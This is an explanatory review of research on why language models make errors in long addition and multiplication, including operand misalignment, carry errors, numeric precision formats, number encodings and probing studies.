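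Misalignment and borderline carries together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 60.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 55.6% of Gemma 3 27B's. Borderline carries were the main problem for Claude, and misalignment was the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also produced answers far longer than the correct one, occasionally by thousands of digits.

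A missed carry may change only one digit, but misaligning the operands can make nearly every digit wrong, including the first ones. For example, 47,382,915 + 21,604,338 = 68,987,253. Shifting the first operand one place to the left gives 473,829,150 + 21,604,338 = 495,433,488, which is about seven times too large.

### How token length affects misalignment

The size of the shift depends on how many digits each token holds. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which put up to three digits in a token, most often shifted an operand by three places. Gemini and Gemma, which use one token per digit, usually shifted it by one. In both cases the shift is one token long, which is what would happen if the model attended to the token next to the correct one.

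GPT-5's accuracy also varied with a period of three digits, and was significantly higher when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a 60-digit number becomes twenty full tokens, while a 61-digit number ends with a single-digit token. How often GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned operands varied with the same period, but the models with one token per digit did not show this pattern.

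These results suggest that a short token at the end of a number makes misalignment more likely. However, models that use single-digit tokens misaligned operands more often overall, so the results do not favour such tokens. Longer tokens may help by giving a model fewer tokens to track. A 60-digit operand takes 60 tokens for Gemini and 20 for GPT-5.

### Whether carry errors are independent

If each borderline carry fails independently with probability p, a model gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. About 20% of the columns in a random sum produce a borderline carry, so a 20-digit sum has about 4 and a 75-digit sum about 15. Longer sums would therefore fail more often even if p stayed the same.

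The researchers tested whether errors on borderline carries are independent, using sums with exactly 15 such carries. If each carry goes wrong independently with probability p, a model gets exactly i carries right before its first mistake with probability p(1 − p)^i. For each model, the researchers chose p to match the overall error rate and then counted how many borderline carries the model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. A model that gradually lost track of the calculation would instead make more errors towards the end.

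Several models were less likely to fail at the last borderline carry, the one nearest the units. This is consistent with *The Shape of Addition*, which reports distinct error patterns for the first and last columns. Carry errors in sums thus seem to occur at a roughly even rate across the interior columns and somewhat less often near the ends, whereas errors in products peak in the middle.

If every digit of a long sum is equally likely to be wrong, most wrong digits will still be in the middle, because most of the digits are there. In a 40-digit answer, 34 digits lie between the first three and the last three. A large number of wrong middle digits is therefore evidence that the middle is harder only if the error rate per digit is also higher there.

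### Newer measurements

All the models in *AI-rithmetic* have successors, and more recent tests of multiplication give mixed results. In April 2026, Balter and colleagues reported tests of Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models on multiplication problems presented as text, images and audio. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the operands by the number of non-zero digits. By this measure, 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Accuracy was often close to zero on problems that scored above 100.

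In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even when they failed to multiply them, so misreading explains few of the errors. But a model can read a number correctly and still lose track of some of its digits during a calculation, so these checks do not show that it holds the numbers precisely throughout.

The newest models did much better on an informal test. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) tests models five times on each of seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In an update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

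No model solved the nine-digit product in the May 2025 test. However, that test may have marked correct answers as wrong because JavaScript had rounded the expected answer, so comparing its results with the later test's is unreliable. The product may well also appear in training text, since the two numbers contain the digits 1 to 9 in order.

More importantly, models could write out their working during the test. In the 2025 round, o3-mini-high used a recursive strategy for one product, and o3-mini replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766 to simplify the calculation. The perfect scores show that leading models could multiply long numbers by mid-2026, but much of that ability may come from intermediate steps that a direct answer leaves out.

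## Does lost precision explain the wrong middle digits?

If a model represented only the rough size of a product and its last two digits, it would get the first and last digits of the answer right but often get the middle ones wrong. This is the strongest argument that lost precision causes the errors, because researchers have found both kinds of representation in models, and together they predict which digits will be wrong. The argument applies mainly to products, since errors in long sums don't clearly peak in the middle.

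### A rough size plus a remainder

The product of 4738 and 2915 is 13,811,270. If a model represents the product's size to within 2% and its remainder after division by 100, which is 70, this information narrows the product to the 5,525 numbers between 13,535,045 and 14,087,495 that end in 70.

| Place | Correct digit | Digits still possible | Share of candidates with the correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
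| Ten millions | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Millions | 3 | 3 or 4 | 84% |
| Hundred thousands | 8 | 5 to 9, or 0 | 18% |
| Ten thousands | 1 | any | 9% |
| Thousands | 1 | any | 10% |
| Hundreds | 2 | any | 10% |
| Tens | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Units | 0 | 0 | 100% |

This is close to the U-shape that Deng and colleagues measured in products. To single out the right product, the model would need either an estimate of the product's size accurate to within about 0.0004% or the product's remainder after division by a million.

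Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers in much this way. Researchers traced how it answers 36 + 59 by replacing part of the network with a more readable approximation, built from features that each respond to a recognisable property. In one path, which uses rough values, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In a parallel path, which uses last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

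Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for rough size left the last-digit path intact. However, suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so the account is incomplete.

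Two paths are enough here because only one or two numbers within 5 of the estimate have the right last digit. For 47,382,915 + 21,604,338 = 68,987,253, knowing the sum to within 5% and its last digit would leave about 690,000 candidates.

The hypothesis about long results is an inference from short sums like this one. Zhou and colleagues proposed that long waves give a sum's size and short waves give its remainder, but they proposed this only for sums up to 520. Deng and colleagues and Bai and colleagues studied the middle digits that models get wrong in products, and they explain these errors in other ways.

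For lost precision to be the cause, four things would have to be true:

- A single internal vector fails to fix every digit of a large number.
- The model calculates from that vector, rather than from digits stored at their own positions.
- The information missing from the vector concerns the middle digits.
- Restoring the precision removes the errors.

### What one vector contains

There is fairly good evidence that small models don't represent a long number exactly in a single vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes at the last token of a long number rarely recovered digits from several tokens earlier. Linear probes for size were typically off by a few percent at best. But both results are only lower bounds on the precision the vector holds, and a recent experiment shows how far such a bound can be below the actual precision.

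In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to add numbers of up to 15 digits, and it got 94% of new sums in that range right. They then gave it pairs of numbers below 1,000 to add and applied a linear probe to the vector at the end of the prompt. The probe recovered the last digit of the first number 87% of the time and of the second 98% of the time, but the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

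The model must encode more than the probe found. About half of these sums are below 1,000, and Llama 3.2 writes each of those as a single token. To get them right, it needs the last digit at the same position where the probe failed to find it. If the model was about as accurate on these short sums as on its training range, a probe that read everything the model needed would score above 50%.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a Fourier peak means a probe can read remainders. Fu and colleagues prove that the peak can persist while the best linear readout's accuracy falls towards chance. So the hypothesis's assumption that the remainder is known needs its own test.

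### Where the calculation gets its digits

An imprecise summary of a number can affect the model's answer only if the model calculates from it. In the one sum that Zhu and colleagues patched digit by digit, Mistral 7B took each digit from that digit's own position and did not use the summary of the value at the end of the number.

Bai and colleagues found the same kind of arrangement in the small transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers perfectly as they gradually removed the written-out steps from its training. The model has two layers with four attention heads each.

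In the first layer, each head attends to just two digits, one from each operand, and stores information about their product at the current position. The second layer retrieves this information when the model writes the answer. The hundreds digit, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus any carry from the lower columns. The model stored information about a₂b₀ while reading b₀ and about the other two products while reading b₂, so the second layer attends to those positions to retrieve it.

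This method never requires a single vector to hold a whole operand. The individual digits are also easy to distinguish. In the model's last layer, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Six waves account for 99% of the variation there, compared with about 56% if the digits were arranged at random.

This model is tiny and was trained on one task, so large language models may multiply differently. They may well use a gathered value to estimate the first digits of a product, where a rough size is enough. But when a tokenizer splits a long number into chunks of up to three digits, the model also has a separate vector for each chunk, and probes can read numbers below 1,000 from such vectors almost perfectly. The model therefore has a long number as a series of short, precisely stored ones, and the difficulty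 is in combining them.

### Which digits are missing

The operand digits that go missing are mostly outside the middle. At the last token of Llama 3.2 1B, the leading digits faded because they were furthest from that token. A rough encoding of the number's size might restore the first one or two digits and leave a gap after them, but nobody has shown this by probing each digit of a long number.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* reports accuracies for each digit of three-digit operands in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 5, small neural networks read the hundreds, tens and units digits of the first operand with accuracies of 95.0%, 88.3% and 95.0%, and those of the second with accuracies of 98.3%, 99.6% and 100%. Accuracy dips at the middle digit for the first operand but not for the second, so these figures don't show a consistent pattern.

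The middle digits of results are missing from the internal representation. Bai and colleagues compared their successful model with the one trained without written-out steps, which never learned the middle digits. They probed both models for each column's total, including the carry, and the probe's errors were much larger for the model that failed.

A probe would give the same result for a model that never calculated the middle digits as for one that calculated them and then lost them. In both cases, the vector would contain the number's rough size and perhaps its last digits, but not the middle ones. The lost-precision hypothesis may therefore correctly describe the model's state just before it answers and still be wrong about the cause. Only an experiment that changes the precision can distinguish the two cases.

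### Coarser and finer number formats

The most direct way to change precision is to change how the computer stores each coordinate of a vector. Llama 3.1 8B normally runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or about 2.4 decimal digits. Float32 keeps about seven decimal digits.

A single bfloat16 coordinate can't hold 47,382,915 exactly; the nearest value it can hold is 47,448,064. But four coordinates could hold the number's digits exactly in pairs, as 47, 38, 29 and 15, because bfloat16 can represent every whole number up to 256. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates at each position.

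Rounding is also unlikely to corrupt digits represented as positions on a circle. If two coordinates held only the position on the circle, rounding them to bfloat16 would shift the angle by at most about 0.2°, while neighbouring digits are 36° apart. In a real model, the coordinates also contain other information, which makes them larger and the rounding coarser. Even so, a single rounding could hardly turn one digit into another unless the circle made up a very small part of the vector.

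*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory of low-precision transformers. It examines how wide the vectors must be as the numbers get longer, for transformers that have a fixed number of layers and write the answer directly. In the table, n is the number of digits. "Low precision" means a fixed number of bits per coordinate, and "standard precision" means the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length.

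| Task | Width needed at low precision | Width needed at standard precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | at most about n² | constant |
| Adding many numbers | more than any polynomial | constant |
| Multiplying two numbers | more than any polynomial | at most about n² |

Counting explains the difference. Adding a long list of zeros and ones amounts to counting the ones, and a neuron with a fixed number of bits can't hold the count once the list is long enough. Feng and colleagues use the known result that a logic circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can't compute whether most of its inputs are ones unless it is enormous. A low-precision transformer of fixed depth is no more powerful than such a circuit. Long multiplication involves the same kind of counting, because the middle columns hold more partial products as the numbers grow.

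This connects precision with the middle of a product, but the theorems concern what happens as numbers grow without limit. They don't imply that any particular model lacks the precision for four- or five-digit numbers. A proof that a suitable network exists also doesn't mean that training will find it.

The experiments are suggestive but hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch in either float32 or bfloat16. The table shows how often the models added two decimal numbers correctly.

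| Digits | float32 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 16 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| 24 | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| 32 | 99.2% | 94.1% |

Accuracy fell with length only in bfloat16, as one would expect if rounding errors affected longer sums more. Precision made a much larger difference for multiplication. In bfloat16, accuracy dropped markedly at three-digit factors in three-layer models and at four-digit factors in five-layer models.

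However, the models were also trained in these formats. Training adjusts each weight by tiny amounts, and bfloat16 can round such adjustments away, so the low-precision models may have learned a worse method instead of carrying out a good one imprecisely. A cleaner test would be to train a model in float32 and switch it to bfloat16 after training. The results also cover only whole answers, so they don't show whether the extra errors were in the middle digits.

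Feng and colleagues also compressed Llama 3.1 8B from bfloat16 to a 4-bit format. Accuracy fell on every task, by up to nearly 20 percentage points when the model added three numbers. But this compression rounds the model's weights, not its activations, and so alters everything the model has learned. The result shows only that damaging a model hurts its arithmetic. Running the model in float32 to see whether the middle digits improve would be a more useful experiment, but Feng and colleagues did not try it.

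### Embeddings that hold every digit

Another way to restore precision is to give the model exact numbers at the start. Better embeddings can help a great deal with short sums, as they did when Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the number embeddings of a model already trained on text. The new embeddings made calculation easier but didn't add precision, since each number had its own token in both cases and the original embeddings already identified it exactly.

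The same distinction separates two codes that put an entire number into a single token. FoNE uses one circle for each power of ten. BitTokens, which Kreitner and colleagues designed, uses the bits computers use to store decimal numbers: one for the sign, several for the order of magnitude and the rest for the digits. Both codes can hold numbers with many digits exactly. Kreitner and colleagues report that small language models learned to solve basic arithmetic almost perfectly with BitTokens, but the researchers argue that FoNE is poorly suited to multiplication.

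Their proof uses a counting argument. If each circle can be read to only about ten distinct positions, several circles are needed to identify a long number. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, so one circle from each is enough. The fifth digit from the right depends on the last five digits of both factors, so the model has to combine five circles from each. Kreitner and colleagues show that this calculation is equivalent to multiplying the digits in pairs, adding up the columns and carrying, all of which the model still has to do even if the circles are exact.

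BitTokens is the best evidence that changing how numbers are encoded can fix errors in direct multiplication. But it changes precision, form and token count at once. A model with BitTokens also outputs the whole product in a single step, so it can't leave any digits for later steps.

Barman and colleagues tested exact inputs on longer sums. Their encoder combines circles, whose periods run up to 10¹² by default, with a code for the number's logarithm. For GPT-2 small, the encoder replaced the ordinary number tokens, and a separate decoder produced the sum. For the larger models, they added the encoder's output to the ordinary token embeddings. They also gave Qwen3-0.6B a different aid, which marks each digit's column but adds no information about its value.

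| Model and longest operands in training | Method | Within the training range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Ordinary text | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Number encoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | Ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | Number encoder | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
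| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Number encoder | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Column markers | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The encoder clearly helped within the training range, but precision may not be the reason. GPT-2's decoder also had direct access to the operands' digits, sorted by column, so it didn't have to find the right ones. For 20-digit numbers, the encoder's circles determine only the last twelve digits and its size code gives roughly the first few, which leaves the gap in the middle that the hypothesis describes. Qwen3 still got 98.5% of these sums right, presumably because it could read the remaining digits from the ordinary tokens.

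In Llama, training with the encoder raised the probe's accuracy for the last digit of a sum from 12.7% to 84.8%, yet the model still failed on operands three digits longer than any it had trained on. Barman and colleagues conclude that better access to numerical information isn't enough for the model to extend the procedure to longer numbers. They tested the encoder only on addition, so we still don't know whether lost precision explains the wrong middle digits in products.

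Other repairs have the same limitation. Adjusting badly read embeddings fixed a minority of errors in one small model. Steering an activation towards the right answer, or supplying the correct carry in a sum, fixes more errors but gives the model a result it was supposed to calculate.

Language models can fail at long multiplication even when their inputs are exact. Bai and colleagues represented each digit as one of only ten symbols, which kept the operands exact, but the model trained in the ordinary way still failed. Kreitner and colleagues gave eight larger, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models that did little or no reasoning before answering were excellent at addition and very poor at multiplication. If they had lost digits of the operands while reading them, their additions should have suffered too.

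### Telling lost precision from its rivals

Even if the model represents the operands exactly, it could lose precision later, during the calculation. In that case, a wrong middle digit should still depend on all the operand digits that determine the correct one, but noisily. Four other explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model never learned to use distant digits | Changing certain operand digits has no effect on an answer digit that depends on them |
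| The carry isn't ready in time | The errors disappear if the model writes the units first |
| The model misaligns the operands | The wrong answer matches the result for shifted operands |
| The model has the right answer but doesn't write it | A probe finds the right digit in most of the cases the model gets wrong |

Bai and colleagues tested whether the models use distant digits by changing one operand digit at a time and measuring how much the scores for each product digit changed. They did this 1,000 times for every combination. In the model that multiplied perfectly, the middle digits responded to the operand digits they depend on, but in the model that failed, some of these connections were missing. This is hard to explain as noise, but it is what one would expect if the model had never learned those connections.

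They then trained the failing design again to predict the next digit, but also required two attention heads in the second layer to predict the column total. Accuracy rose from under 1% to 99%. The network's size and inputs were unchanged, so neither can have limited the original model. The new task taught the model to calculate something it had not been calculating. This could be described as restoring precision, since the task rewards an accurate running total, but the model that learned from written-out steps reached 100% without any such reward.

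*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* attributes the difficulty to the layout of the calculation instead. It shows that a network with only 321 parameters can multiply when the partial products are arranged on a two-dimensional grid. However, that network works through the grid in many small local steps, which a model answering directly can't do. Both accounts attribute the difficulty to how the model combines digits rather than how precisely it stores them.

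Late carries can't explain the failure in Bai and colleagues' experiments, because their models wrote the units first. They are a more plausible explanation for errors in addition, because models may check only the next column for a carry. An intervention by Baeumel and colleagues revealed a separate pathway that detects a carry from the next column. The architecture doesn't impose this limit, though. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* describes models with at most 10 million parameters that write the leading digit first and still add almost perfectly, using an exact method to find carries in time. In long sums, however, late carries and imprecisely estimated carries produce such similar errors that the existing data can't fully distinguish them.

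Misalignment is the easiest to recognise, because a shifted operand usually makes the answer far too large or too small, whereas a rough size code would keep it close. It accounts for many of the errors leading models made in long sums. The column markers in Qwen3-0.6B also suggest that alignment is a bottleneck. On the longest sums, they were more than three times as effective as the number encoder, although they carried no information about the digits.

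The last explanation, that models often have the right answer but don't write it, has some support from short sums. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used 800 additions of three-digit numbers, half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong. In the model's deeper layers, probes could read the correct first digit of the sum more than 90% of the time. Even if the probes were correct on every sum the model got right, they must also have been correct on over 80% of those it got wrong.

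The probes might have done the addition themselves, because the activations also contain the operands. The researchers argue against this by pointing out that the operands were already readable at layer 5, while the correct answer became readable only much later. The probes are therefore unlikely to have done the whole addition, but they may have finished a calculation that the model left incomplete. The researchers think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer.

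If so, the two explanations overlap, because the model's own output step may incorrectly decode a noisy signal that a trained probe can still decode. The test also covers only the first digit of short sums. In multiplication, the probe used by Štefánik and colleagues didn't find the right answer at any layer for about three quarters of a model's errors. The model may never have calculated the answer, may have lost it, or may have stored it in a form the probe couldn't read.
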